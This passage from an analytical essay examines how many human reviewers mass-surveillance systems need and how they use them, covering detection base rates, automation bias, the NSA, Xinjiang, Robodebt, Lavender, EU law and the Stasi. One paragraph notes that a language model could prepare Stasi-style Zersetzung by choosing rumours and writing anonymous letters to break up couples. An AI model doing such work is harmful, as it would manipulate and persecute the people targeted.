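The measured correlations come from Hossain and colleagues and concern judgements about which answer is better, so they are only a rough guide to how models would err on intercepted calls. The small models in the second row would make poor checks despite the promising figures, because they were right only about two times in three.

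A second check helps more if it uses evidence the first lacked. It could go back to the recording, or look up whether Katrin's mother has ordered new carpets. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* similarly advises doctors to follow a positive result with a different kind of test. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) notes that requiring two positive results usually raises precision, but may not if the tests are highly correlated.

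Better evidence can make automated alerts more accurate. Customers graded 1,088 alerts from Microsoft's AI threat detector about attacks on their computer systems, and 80.1 percent were correct, according to *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026). The detector looks for missing pieces of security incidents, where real attacks are far more common than in a random sample of computer activity. It was least precise about the beginning of an attack, when there was little other evidence to compare. Police who want to stop a group before it has done anything usually have little evidence too.

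### Reviewing only the top of the list

Few services can hire thousands of reviewers when a program produces more flags. A service with a fixed staff can have the program score each flag, then review only the highest-scoring ones. Khaleghpour and McKinney (2026) evaluate fraud detectors this way in *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks*. Their measure, "precision at K", is the share of the K highest-scoring transactions that are illicit, where K can be the number that analysts have time to review.

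If the police have 200 reviewers and no second check, they can examine 3,077 of the 161,568 flags each week, or 1.9 percent. If they examined flags in random order, they would find about 30 members. If the scores put half of the correctly flagged members at the top of the list, the reviewers would find 792, and a quarter of the flags they examined would be correct. The other 792 would be among the 158,491 flags that nobody examined. An outsider might think the system was precise and well staffed, because the shortage of reviewers shows up only as missed cases.

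A shorter list of alerts usually contains a smaller share of false alarms but misses more real cases. *Outlier detection in network revenue management* (2021) found this in a system that alerts analysts to scheduled departures with unusual demand. The analysts could review at most 1 percent of departures, and ranking the alerts helped most when the list was short.

The choice of program also depends on the base rate. In Hu's comparison, the model OLMo-2-7B missed 54 percent of harmful items. It still had the lowest weighted total of errors when at most 5 percent of items were harmful and a miss counted no more than a false alarm, because it raised few false alarms and there were few harmful items to miss. Police who consider one missed member worse than a hundred wasted reviews would choose a different program.

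Ranking can also miss the same people every week. If a member speaks an unusual dialect and the program always gives calls in that dialect a low score, that person will never reach the top of the list. The police would have a chance to discover this if reviewers spent some of their time on a random sample of calls.

An office with enough reviewers on average can still have too few at certain times, which matters when flags must be examined quickly. In Brazil a bank can hold a suspicious instant payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and if no analyst has decided by then, the payment goes through. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulated this system. Under one schedule, 52 percent of the alerts expired. Scheduling the same number of working hours to match when alerts arrived reduced this to 2 percent. The Stasi's mail readers had the same problem with their twelve-hour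 deadline.

### Regimes that need little precision

The calculations so far assume that the police want to avoid punishing innocent people. A regime that does not mind punishing them could act on every flag without reviewers. *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2011) argues that a rational dictator with poor information about enemies will knowingly kill and imprison people who are not enemies, and tests the argument against records of Stalin's three major repressions. Stalin's secret police had little reason to be careful. According to VoxEU's *The dictator’s approach to electoral patterns*, their superiors judged them, much like factory managers, by whether they fulfilled planned "limits".

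Such a regime needs far fewer reviewers, but false alarms still weaken people's reason to obey it. People obey out of fear only if obedience makes punishment less likely. After one pass, an innocent person has a 1 percent chance of punishment and a member of an underground group a 99 percent chance, so staying out of such groups greatly reduces the risk. If the regime acted on every flag from weekly passes, within a year it would punish 41 percent of innocent people, or 6.5 million, to reach 1,600 group members. Obedience would then offer much less protection. The regime could make fewer passes or act only on the highest scores, but it would then discover new groups later or miss more of their members.

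A regime can also define dissent so broadly that the base rate is high. The following table keeps the detection rate at 99 percent and the false-positive rate at 1 percent.

| Share of people sought | Correct flags per pass | False flags per pass | Precision | Reviewers for weekly passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,584 | 159,984 | 1% | 10,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15,840 | 159,840 | 9% | 11,400 |
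| 1 in 100 | 158,400 | 158,400 | 50% | 20,600 |
| 1 in 10 | 1,584,000 | 144,000 | 92% | 112,300 |

Minxin Pei estimates that China's two main watch lists cover between 0.5 and 0.9 percent of the population, which is close to the figure in the third row. If the regime objects to anyone who complains about it, the last row may be more realistic. In that row, 92 percent of flags are correct, so the regime could check a small sample and accept the rest, but it would still have to decide what to do about 1.6 million people.

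## How human review works in practice

The staffing estimates so far assume that a reviewer spends two hours on each flag. Several governments have combined automated detection with human judgement for years, and the time they spend on each flag ranges from a few seconds to many hours.

### Reports of child abuse material

In the United States, an online company that becomes aware of child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the CyberTipline. A nonprofit, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), runs the tipline and passes the reports to police. Many companies find the material by hash matching. Software computes a short code, or hash, from each uploaded file and compares it with the hashes of files that people have already identified as abuse material.

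According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the tipline received 21.3 million reports that year, all but about 170,000 of them from companies. About 1.9 million could be traced to a particular US state. If each of those took two hours to check, they alone would occupy about 2,400 full-time investigators for a year. NCMEC marked 53,000 reports as urgent, or about one in 400.

Hash matching saves reviewers a great deal of work because a person has to judge a file only once, and software can then recognise every copy. NCMEC's analysts labelled 14.6 million files in 2025. One child's images have turned up 1.4 million times in 20 years. Hash matching works much less well for conversations, which rarely repeat word for word.

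The Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* summarises a 2024 study based on interviews with 66 people at technology companies, police forces and other organisations. The police had more reports than they could handle, but their greater difficulty was deciding which to investigate first. An officer might have two reports, each of someone uploading a single illegal image. One investigation would lead nowhere and the other would reveal that the uploader was abusing a child, but the officer could not tell from the reports which was which. Better software could not rank them either without other information, such as earlier reports about the same person.

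Companies often leave useful information out of their reports to NCMEC. In 2025, more than one in ten company reports lacked enough information for NCMEC to work out where the offence had happened. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million reports about suspected material in the data it used to train models, and none had usable information about an offender or victim. NCMEC says Amazon's reports improved in early 2026.

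The law adds to the work of reviewing reports. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that the government needs a warrant to open a reported file unless someone at the company has already looked at it. Companies often send hash matches that no employee has opened, partly to spare their staff from seeing them. NCMEC can't open those files, and the police may need a warrant even for a tasteless joke that thousands of people have shared. Companies had to keep the evidence for only 90 days, so they had often deleted it by the time officers got back to them.

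Congress extended that period to a year in the REPORT Act of May 2024. Tech Policy Press' *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024) found that lawmakers and others had acted on several of the Stanford recommendations within 100 days. But the REPORT Act also required companies to report the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking, and enticement reports rose 158 percent in 2025, to 1.4 million. It is still unclear what share of reports leads to an arrest. The Stanford Internet Observatory recommended that NCMEC and the police work with researchers to find out.

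### Suspicious payments

Banks use software to monitor customers' payments and raise alerts, and bank employees decide which alerts to turn into suspicious-activity reports. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, where police and other agencies can search them.

The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 large banks, which in 2017 reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious-activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, the police followed up a median of 4 percent of reports. If that was typical, about one alert in 600 led to follow-up from the police. The banks employed over 14,000 people on this and related duties, probably more than the Stasi had to run its informants. Even if they had done nothing but review alerts, they would have had only about 1.4 hours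 for each.

The institute lobbies for banks, which want lighter rules, and police can also use a report without contacting the bank that wrote it. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025* is more favourable. Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports that year, and agencies searched FinCEN's data 63.9 million times. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, searched it in 94 percent of their cases. But only 11.7 percent of the investigations they opened had started from a filing, so they were usually looking for more information about someone they already suspected.

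The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank critical of these rules, estimates that the IRS conducted 2,631 criminal investigations in 2025, of which about 310 began with a filing of some kind. About 275 of those began with a suspicious-activity report, or roughly one investigation for every 17,000 such reports that banks filed. The IRS is one of hundreds of agencies with access to the filings. The FBI arrested 5,957 people with some link to them, though FinCEN does not say how often a filing prompted the investigation. There is no overall figure for the share of reports that police act on. *Government watchdog* (2022), in ABA Banking Journal, reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that agencies mostly do not record how they use the reports.

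Banks must report every cash transaction over $10,000, whether or not it looks suspicious. They filed about 167 million of these reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). Law enforcement agencies looked at about 5.4 percent of them in FinCEN's search portal. The threshold has not changed since 1972, according to Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). If it had risen with inflation, it would have reached $72,880 by 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90 percent fewer reports each year since 2014.

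AI may soon write many of the suspicious-activity reports. Banks told the Bank Policy Institute that each report takes them 21.41 hours on average, while FinCEN estimated 1.98 hours, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. Writing 4.8 million reports would take 64,000 full-time employees at the banks' figure and about 5,900 at FinCEN's. Software that gathers the records and drafts the text would save much of this work. But a specialist told Thomson Reuters in April 2026 that AI agents would lead banks to file more reports, and "not necessarily better" ones. More reports would give the police more to read. The increase seems likely, since banks already prefer filing too much to missing something, and the effort of writing reports is one of the few things that limits how many they file.

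### The NSA's telephone records

From 2001 the NSA collected records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. David Medine described how the programme worked in his testimony to Congress, *Statement of David Medine* (2014). He chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a government watchdog that had examined the programme with access to classified material.

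An NSA analyst could start a search only from a telephone number that one of 22 designated officials had approved. The official had to find reasonable grounds to link the number to terrorism. The analyst could then look up every number in contact with it, every number in contact with those, and so on for three steps. From 2012 a computer ran these searches automatically and put the results in a separate database. If each telephone was in contact with 75 new ones, a single approval would bring in about 428,000 numbers. The NSA used fewer than 300 starting numbers in 2012, which 22 officials could easily approve, but nobody could have examined all the results.

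After Edward Snowden leaked details of the programme in 2013, officials and members of Congress claimed that NSA surveillance had stopped 54 terrorist plots. ProPublica's *Claim on “Attacks Thwarted” by NSA Spreads Despite Lack of Evidence* (2013) traced the claim through speeches, letters and press reports. Keith Alexander, then head of the NSA, conceded to a Senate committee that not all 54 cases were plots and that only 13 had any connection to the United States. The agency named just one case in which its surveillance had played the dominant role, which involved a San Diego man who had sent $8,500 to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab.

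The oversight board found no case in which the telephone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack. New America, a think tank, examined the cases of 225 people and also found that the records had no discernible effect on preventing attacks.

The FBI had to follow up leads from Stellarwind, an earlier version of the programme. According to Government Technology's *What's the Evidence Mass Surveillance Works*, an internal review classed 1.2 percent of the leads from 2001 to 2004 as useful, meaning that they made a substantive contribution to identifying a terrorist or a possible informant. Agents therefore had to deal with more than 80 other leads for each useful one in that period. The review classed no leads after 2004 as useful.

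Ball, who reported on the Snowden documents for the Guardian, argues that the NSA collected more than it could analyse, and that language models have since removed this obstacle. The board's findings on the telephone records point to a different problem, because the NSA had already automated the searches and the records mostly duplicated what the FBI was finding out by other means. A language model can't recover a conversation from a list of telephone numbers. Ball's argument is more convincing for messages and recorded calls, which contain far more to analyse.

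Congress ended the bulk programme in 2015 and let the NSA request records from telephone companies instead. The NSA still received 434 million records in 2018, covering more than 19 million telephone numbers, according to the PCLOB. The New York Times later reported that this smaller programme had cost about $100 million over four years and had twice produced information the FBI did not already have. The NSA shut it down in 2019.

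### Xinjiang's police platform

In Xinjiang, a region of western China where most Uyghurs live, the police act on a much larger share of flags. Their Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officers' visits, and flags people as suspicious. According to leaked police bulletins obtained by ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, the platform flagged 24,412 people in one week in June 2017. Within that week the authorities put 15,683 of them in internment camps and arrested another 706, or 67 percent in all.

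The Irish Times' *China Cables* also reports that officers put a further 2,096 people under preventive surveillance and had not yet been able to deal with 5,508. Some people on the list could not be found, and others had died but someone else was still using their identity cards. If the 5,508 were all unfinished cases, about 98 percent of the others ended in internment, arrest or surveillance. The Chinese government called the documents "pure fabrication", but an expert on classified Chinese documents judged them authentic.

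This share doesn't measure accuracy, because the authorities treated so many things as suspicious. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) examined a copy of the app that officers use to communicate with the platform. It flags people who use more electricity than normal, avoid their front door, use a phone registered to someone else, or have any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp. In a later report, covered in the South China Morning Post's *China's big data policing platform 'arbitrarily' targets Uygurs in Xinjiang*, Human Rights Watch found that officials had used reasons such as being "born after the 1980s".

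On paper, a person reviewed each case. The app sent an officer to investigate, and officials then decided whom to detain. But the app also scored officers on how well they carried out their tasks, and official documents instructed them that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken". An officer took a risk by clearing somebody but very little by sending an innocent person to a camp, so the reviewers had almost no reason to disagree with the platform.

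The system still needed a lot of labour. Officers had to visit homes, record people's height, blood type and electricity meter readings, and find and detain the people on the lists. The authorities saved work mainly by not checking whether flags were correct.

### Robodebt and Lavender

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government left the checking to the people it accused. From 2015 to 2019 it used tax records to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. These records showed annual earnings, but benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight. The software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight.

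Suppose a student had no earnings from July to December and lived on benefits, then found a job and earned A$26,000 by the end of June, when the Australian tax year ends. The student owed nothing, but the software would assume earnings of A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year and calculate a debt for the 13 fortnights on benefits. Anyone with irregular work could have the same problem.

Officials had previously looked into such discrepancies themselves, if necessary by asking employers for pay records, and handled about 20,000 cases a year. At its peak, Robodebt, which used basic arithmetic and no AI, started about 20,000 cases a week. Recipients had to find old payslips to prove the software wrong, and if they didn't, the debt usually stood. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission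 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

The Israeli army reportedly used a system called Lavender to choose people to kill. In April 2024 +972 Magazine published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it had marked up to 37,000 as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample of several hundred and found that about 90 percent were correct. The officers said the army then let them treat the output almost as an order. One spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

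At 20 seconds each, one analyst could review all 37,000 names in 206 working hours, or about five weeks. If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it did not belong to an armed group. Checking that they were men would have saved very few of them.

The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a requirement to verify targets does not show how long analysts spent verifying them. Outsiders have no record of individual decisions that could settle the matter.

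### Automation bias

Even conscientious reviewers tend to accept a machine's output, especially when the machine is usually right. Psychologists call this automation bias. Reviewers may stop looking for evidence of their own, or give too little weight to evidence that contradicts the output.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this with 27 radiologists. The radiologists sorted 50 breast X-rays into the standard categories for suspected cancer. Each X-ray came with a suggestion that was supposedly from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

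| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the best group got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. These specialists were looking at the original images. A police reviewer who sees only a machine's summary of a call has less information to work from.

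When almost all flags are false, reviewers are more likely to make the opposite mistake and dismiss correct flags. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search pictures for hidden objects. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. Airport screeners face the same difficulty. In the earlier example of a search for underground groups, about one flag in a hundred was correct. If reviewers missed 30 percent of the correct flags, they would dismiss about 475 of the 1,584 members that the program had found.

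A service can test its reviewers by mixing in cases whose answers it already knows. It could also have them record their own judgement before seeing the machine's, though this takes longer because they have to examine the material from scratch.

### Whether AI can do the review

Suppose a bank's software raises an alert about a café owner who deposits $9,000 in cash every Friday. The amount is just under the $10,000 reporting threshold, so the owner could be splitting up larger sums to avoid a report. In 2026 an AI agent with access to the records can investigate the alert, which might take a human analyst a day. It can review the café's account history, look up its owners in the company register, compare its takings with those of similar cafés and search for other alerts at the same address. It can then write up the case with a link to the evidence for every statement.

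This counts as full review because the agent can conclude that the alert was false and close it. The agents that Lermen and colleagues used to identify anonymous forum users cost at most $4 per search. At that price, one inquiry into each of the 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports would cost about $19 million. Having an investigator spend two hours on each would cost $480 million at the $50 an hour that Bankston and Soltani assumed. An agent may still repeat the mistakes of the model that raised the alert, particularly if both rely on the same records.

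Some of the information reviewers need is not in the records. The café owner may also cater for weddings and get paid in cash. An AI agent could message the owner to ask, but the owner might ignore it or lie. An investigator can visit the café on a Friday, count the customers and talk to the staff. The Stanford study found the same difficulty with reports of abuse images. Officers learned whether a child was in danger only by investigating the uploader.

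Courts also want a person who can answer for the evidence. The US Constitution allows warrants only on probable cause "supported by Oath or affirmation". An AI agent can draft the statement, but an officer has to swear to it, because a program cannot take an oath or be punished for perjury. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors could not submit a laboratory's certificate that a substance was cocaine without giving the defendant the chance to question the analyst who had tested it. Few flags lead to a trial, so these rules still allow a service to let software close the great majority and keep its human witnesses for the rest.

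It is easier to fake taking responsibility for a decision than to fake testimony about what one saw. An official who signs 400 AI-written files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, so they are legally responsible for every decision but can know very little about any of them. US courts disagree about whether an employee of the company that reports an abuse image must have looked at the file before police may open it without a warrant. Where judges require an employee to have looked, a check by a better program will not be enough.

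### Laws that require a human decision

The best-known law of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal effects or affect them in a similarly serious way. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A separate EU directive covers police work on crime. Its Article 11 bans solely automated decisions that harm a person unless a law allows them and lets that person ask for human intervention. Neither the regulation nor the directive covers national security.

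Everything then depends on the word "solely". Guidance that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 says that a token gesture does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Courts have applied similar standards:

- In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases. The court was not persuaded that their part had been much more than symbolic, and noted that nobody had spoken to the drivers.
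- In the *SCHUFA* case the same year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. A bank cannot avoid the rule merely by having a clerk pass on the result.
- In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled on the screening of air passengers. Officials must check each match individually, using clear and objective criteria, and the authorities may not use self-learning systems that change those criteria without human intervention. The court reasoned that people could not review a match properly if they could not tell why the program had made it.

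These rulings depend on what the reviewers knew and whether they could realistically have said no. None sets a minimum time per case, but a 20-second check of a target's sex would still fail their standard. Xinjiang's reviews probably would too, because the officers had the authority to clear people but good reason not to use it.

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer's estimate of whether an offender would commit another crime, but not to let it determine the sentence. The EU's AI Act (2024) is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though lawmakers may exempt police and border authorities where they consider the requirement disproportionate.

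Governments can also relax such laws. The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but in 2025 Parliament replaced it with rules that allow most solely automated decisions, provided that people can contest them and ask for a human to intervene. People now have to request a review instead of getting one in every case, and Robodebt showed that many may never ask.

### A physical limit or a chosen one

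The table shows how many people would be needed to spend two hours on each case, if a reviewer works 1,600 hours a year.

| System | Cases | What happened to them | Full-time reviewers for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberTipline, reports to US states, 2025 | 1.9 million | Share acted on unknown | 2,400 |
| US suspicious-activity reports, fiscal 2025 | 4.8 million | Share acted on unknown | 6,000 |
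| Xinjiang, if every week resembled that of June 2017 | 1.27 million | 67% interned or arrested | 1,600 |
| Robodebt, whole scheme | 433,000 | Unlawful debts claimed | 540 |
| Lavender, as reported | 37,000 | Number attacked unknown | 46 |

A large state could staff any of these reviews. Reviewing the reported Lavender list in a month instead of a year would have taken about 550 people, and the Israeli army had called up some 300,000 reservists. A full day's work on each Robodebt case would have cost roughly A$500, while the average debt was about A$4,000. Both governments had the resources for careful review and chose not to do it.

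Review comes closer to a physical limit when a state searches its whole population for something rare. The weekly search for underground groups needed about 10,500 reviewers to find 1,600 people, and a search for 16 terrorists would need almost as many. Software that reliably closes false flags could reduce the number of reviewers to a few hundred, but only where the records show whether a flag is false. Where they don't, someone has to investigate further, and AI has so far saved much less of that work.

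A state that skips human review loses its best means of discovering that its software is wrong, but review helps only if the state acts on the findings. In 2014, before Robodebt began, government lawyers warned that using averaged income to calculate debts would probably be unlawful. From 2017, members of an independent tribunal reviewing individual cases repeatedly ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it applied each ruling only to the person concerned and kept sending the same letters to everyone else until late 2019.

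## Acting on what is found

When Stasi officers finished an operational case (OV), they wrote a final report proposing what to do about the target, and a senior officer had to approve it. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, which reproduces the 1976 directive on such cases, the Stasi could start a criminal investigation, try to recruit the target as an informant, or use covert harassment. The report also listed follow-up measures such as travel bans. Some of these actions took far more work than others.

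### Arrests and cheaper penalties

The Stasi's investigation branch had 1,225 staff, who could arrest, interrogate and search people, but other units carried out most of the arrests and searches and ran the prisons. The investigators prepared cases for prosecutors whom the Stasi had picked, and kept a second, internal file that the prosecutors could not see. The branch had about one investigator for every two people who stood trial in 1988. It also looked into industrial accidents, leaflets and protests, so each defendant took up less than half a year of an investigator's time, but dealing with one person this way still took a lot of labour.

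Other penalties took less work. From 1984 the authorities increasingly fined people who took part in protests. Officers could also influence the decisions of employers and public offices, or let a troublesome person emigrate to the West.

### Zersetzung

In the 1950s East German courts gave political opponents long prison terms and sometimes death sentences. These punishments drew criticism from the West, whose money the country increasingly needed. The Stasi therefore turned to a quieter method, *Zersetzung* (decomposition or corrosion). The 1976 directive defined the method's purpose as splintering, paralysing, disorganising and isolating opponents. Officers used it mainly when an arrest would have been politically awkward. An internal draft from about 1978, quoted by the Stasi-Mediathek, recommends methods outside the criminal law to counter the accusation that East Germany prosecuted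 people for their opinions.

Stasi officers spread false rumours, used anonymous letters and telephone calls, and summoned people to government offices. They also arranged for their targets to fail and tried to destroy their personal relationships, according to LAkD (2024), the Brandenburg state office that deals with the legacy of the dictatorship.

Zersetzung took a lot of preparation. Pechmann (1986), a thesis written inside the Stasi, warns that there was no recipe for it, because each measure depended on the material available, the circumstances and the target's personality. An officer had to know a couple well to judge which rumour would make them quarrel. In the "Bekenntnis" ("Confession") case, whose papers the Bundesarchiv has published, officers wrote the opening report in June 1984 but did not draw up the plan for breaking up the group until October 1985. Another Bundesarchiv collection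 covers a discussion circle in Weimar. The Stasi targeted twelve people, and dozens of its staff appear in the file.

Zersetzung had mixed results. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, it brought a peace group in the Berlin district of Pankow almost to a standstill, but the group's most active members joined other movements in the autumn of 1989. In June 1989 the Stasi itself reported that opponents had founded as many new groups as the authorities had managed to dissolve. The report is available in English as GHDI's *Stasi Report on the Size and Structure of the East German Opposition*.

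A language model could now do much of the preparation for Zersetzung. It could read years of a couple's messages, suggest which rumour they would believe and write the anonymous letters in a suitable style. Zersetzung could then be used on many more targets, but it would still not stop people from founding new groups.

### What the party leadership knew in 1989

East Germany's last year is a good test of how much information alone can do for a regime. In the June report, the Stasi counted about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 active members. About 600 of these members had leading roles, and about 60 formed what it called the "hard core", many of whom it named. Main Department XX had almost 1,500 staff, including its district branches, or nearly three for every five activists, although it also had to watch the churches and the arts.

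The Stasi had informants in all the opposition groups and often listened to their leaders' telephone calls. Its central evaluation group wrote 239 domestic reports for the party and state leadership in 1989 (Münkel, 2024, *Herbst ’89 im Blick der Stasi*). Of these, 57 dealt with the opposition and 35 with the churches, but only six with the economy. Erich Honecker, the party leader, received 50 before he lost power in October, and his handwritten notes show that he looked at them. Yet the minutes of only one meeting that year of the Politburo, the party's highest decision-making body, refer directly to one of these reports.

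The Stasi also understood why people were unhappy. On 9 September it listed the reasons people gave for wanting to leave the country, including travel restrictions, shortages, worn-out factories, overbearing managers and propaganda they didn't believe. By early November it was reporting that even managers and loyal party members had lost confidence in the leadership.

The reports had weaknesses. Many blamed Western influence for the opposition, and they did not discuss what the mass demonstrations meant for the party's hold on power. Some never reached the people who needed them. A long report of 10 October on the demonstrations in Leipzig, Dresden and Magdeburg was meant for Politburo members, but the head of the evaluation group kept it inside the ministry. Münkel nevertheless concludes that a lack of information from the Stasi does not explain the leadership's failure to respond.

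The Stasi probably could not have found out in advance whether a mass uprising was coming. On 31 August 1989 Mielke, the minister, asked one of his generals whether "17 June", the date of the 1953 uprising, would break out tomorrow. About two months later opposition groups brought more than half a million people onto the streets within a week, according to the Stasi-Mediathek. In 1991 the economist Timur Kuran explained why such revolutions take everybody by surprise. Suppose that one of ten neighbours would protest alone, a second would join if one person was already protesting, a third if two were, and so on. All ten will end up on the street. If the second neighbour is slightly more cautious and waits for two others, the first will protest alone. The neighbours' opinions are almost the same in both cases, and the second may not know in advance how brave they will be, so reading everybody's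 messages would not fully reveal whether a protest will spread.

### Why the knowledge did not save the state

The leadership often did not want to hear what the Stasi knew. On 5 September, with Honecker ill, the Politburo began to discuss why so many people were leaving. Mielke offered to present the causes within days. Günter Mittag, who was chairing, put him off indefinitely and ended the discussion. The historian Walter Süß describes this in his volume of the Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv handbook.

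When the leaders did act, they ignored a warning. More than 41,000 people had left the country illegally in September, many through Hungary. On 3 October Honecker closed the border with Czechoslovakia, although the Stasi had pointed out the possible effects at home. People turned back at the border fought the police in nearby Dresden for days.

The leaders had also long been reluctant to use force where Westerners could see it. Before the local elections in May, Mielke ordered that security operations be hidden from outsiders. Officers detained 72 people on election day in Leipzig, where there were few Western journalists, but in East Berlin, where there were many, they could not stop activists from observing the count and proving that the results were false. At the meeting that removed him in October, Honecker remarked that Mielke had always wanted to arrest pastors, implying that Honecker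 had stopped him.

The regime accepted the use of force in principle. In June 1989 it had welcomed the killing of protesters in Beijing, as the Bundesarchiv notes. On 8 October Mielke told his officers to update their arrest lists, and the authorities in Leipzig planned to break up the next evening's demonstration. But 70,000 people came, about 27 times the number the Stasi had brought to trial in all of 1988. The local leaders would not risk using force without explicit support from Berlin. Egon Krenz, the Politburo member in charge of security, was busy with the plot against Honecker and did not give it, and after that evening the demonstrators controlled the streets.

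Soviet tanks put down the uprising in 1953. By 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, was letting the allied states choose their own course, which allowed Hungary to open its border to the West. He also advised strongly against violence. Soviet policy was probably the most important of these causes, because without Soviet troops the East German leaders had to decide for themselves whether to shoot at a crowd. The size of the crowd made that decision very dangerous. By 17 October even Mielke was telling the Politburo that they could not start shooting with tanks.

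The Stasi knew who the 60 most important activists were and had more than enough people to arrest them in one night, but it needed permission from politicians who feared the consequences. More analysts, or software to replace them, would therefore have made little difference.

### Penalties without an officer

Much of what people need now depends on a record in a database, so changing the record can itself be a penalty. One command may be enough to block 70,000 bank cards, whereas arresting 70,000 people takes a large force.

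Customers of several rural Chinese banks could not withdraw their savings in 2022, and many planned to travel to the city of Zhengzhou to protest. In June, officials there turned the Covid app health codes of 1,317 of them red, which barred them from public transport and most public places. A 2023 Russian law bars anyone with a military summons in an electronic register from leaving the country. Those who do not report within 20 days also lose the right to drive, borrow money or register property.

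There were several such cases in the United States in 2025:

- **Student records.** Immigration officials compared the names of about 1.3 million foreign students with an FBI criminal-records database. One official testified that 10 to 20 employees did the work and found about 6,400 matches, at least 320 for each employee. The agency then cancelled the records that thousands of students needed to stay in the country legally. Some had only committed traffic offences, and others had faced charges that were later dropped. After more than 100 lawsuits, the government restored the records in April.
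- **Living people recorded as dead.** In April the Social Security Administration entered more than 6,000 living immigrants in its database of dead people. Banks and employers consult this database, so the entry could cost people their accounts and jobs. The government hoped that they would leave the country of their own accord.
- **Closed accounts.** In August the government put Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, on its sanctions list. Guillou told Le Monde that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled a hotel booking in France. American officials did not have to contact him, because companies check their customers against the list.

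Visas are a less clear case. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department was using AI to search foreign students' social media for support for Hamas. By January 2026 the department had revoked more than 100,000 visas in a year, including about 8,000 held by students. It has not published how many of these revocations began with software or how many were mistakes.

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that it had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two in ten removals may have been mistakes. If it removed two million a day, that would be 200,000 to 400,000 mistakes a day. As with Robodebt, the people affected have to find the errors and complain about them.

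These penalties can only take away things that depend on a computer. Blocking a person's card cannot make them reveal who printed a leaflet, and it does not keep people who live near a city square from going there. An officer still has to find a person who stays in the country after their visa is revoked.

Penalties that affect many people at once can also increase the number of opponents. Honecker's decision to close the Czechoslovak border in October 1989 stopped everyone's travel at once, and led people who had only wanted to leave to fight the police. If the Stasi had been able to block the bank accounts of all 70,000 marchers in Leipzig, it might have frightened them into staying at home the next week, or given their families and colleagues a reason to join them.

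### Fear and self-censorship

A regime rarely has to punish most of its critics. In 1988 only about one East German in 6,200 stood trial after a Stasi investigation, yet few people joined the opposition. Many presumably kept quiet because they thought somebody might be listening or did not want to endanger a career or a child's place at university.

People also censor themselves where arrest is very unlikely. In 2016 the legal scholar Jon Penney examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Views fell by almost 30 percent after the Snowden leaks of June 2013. Reading the articles was legal, and very few readers could have expected the police to visit them.

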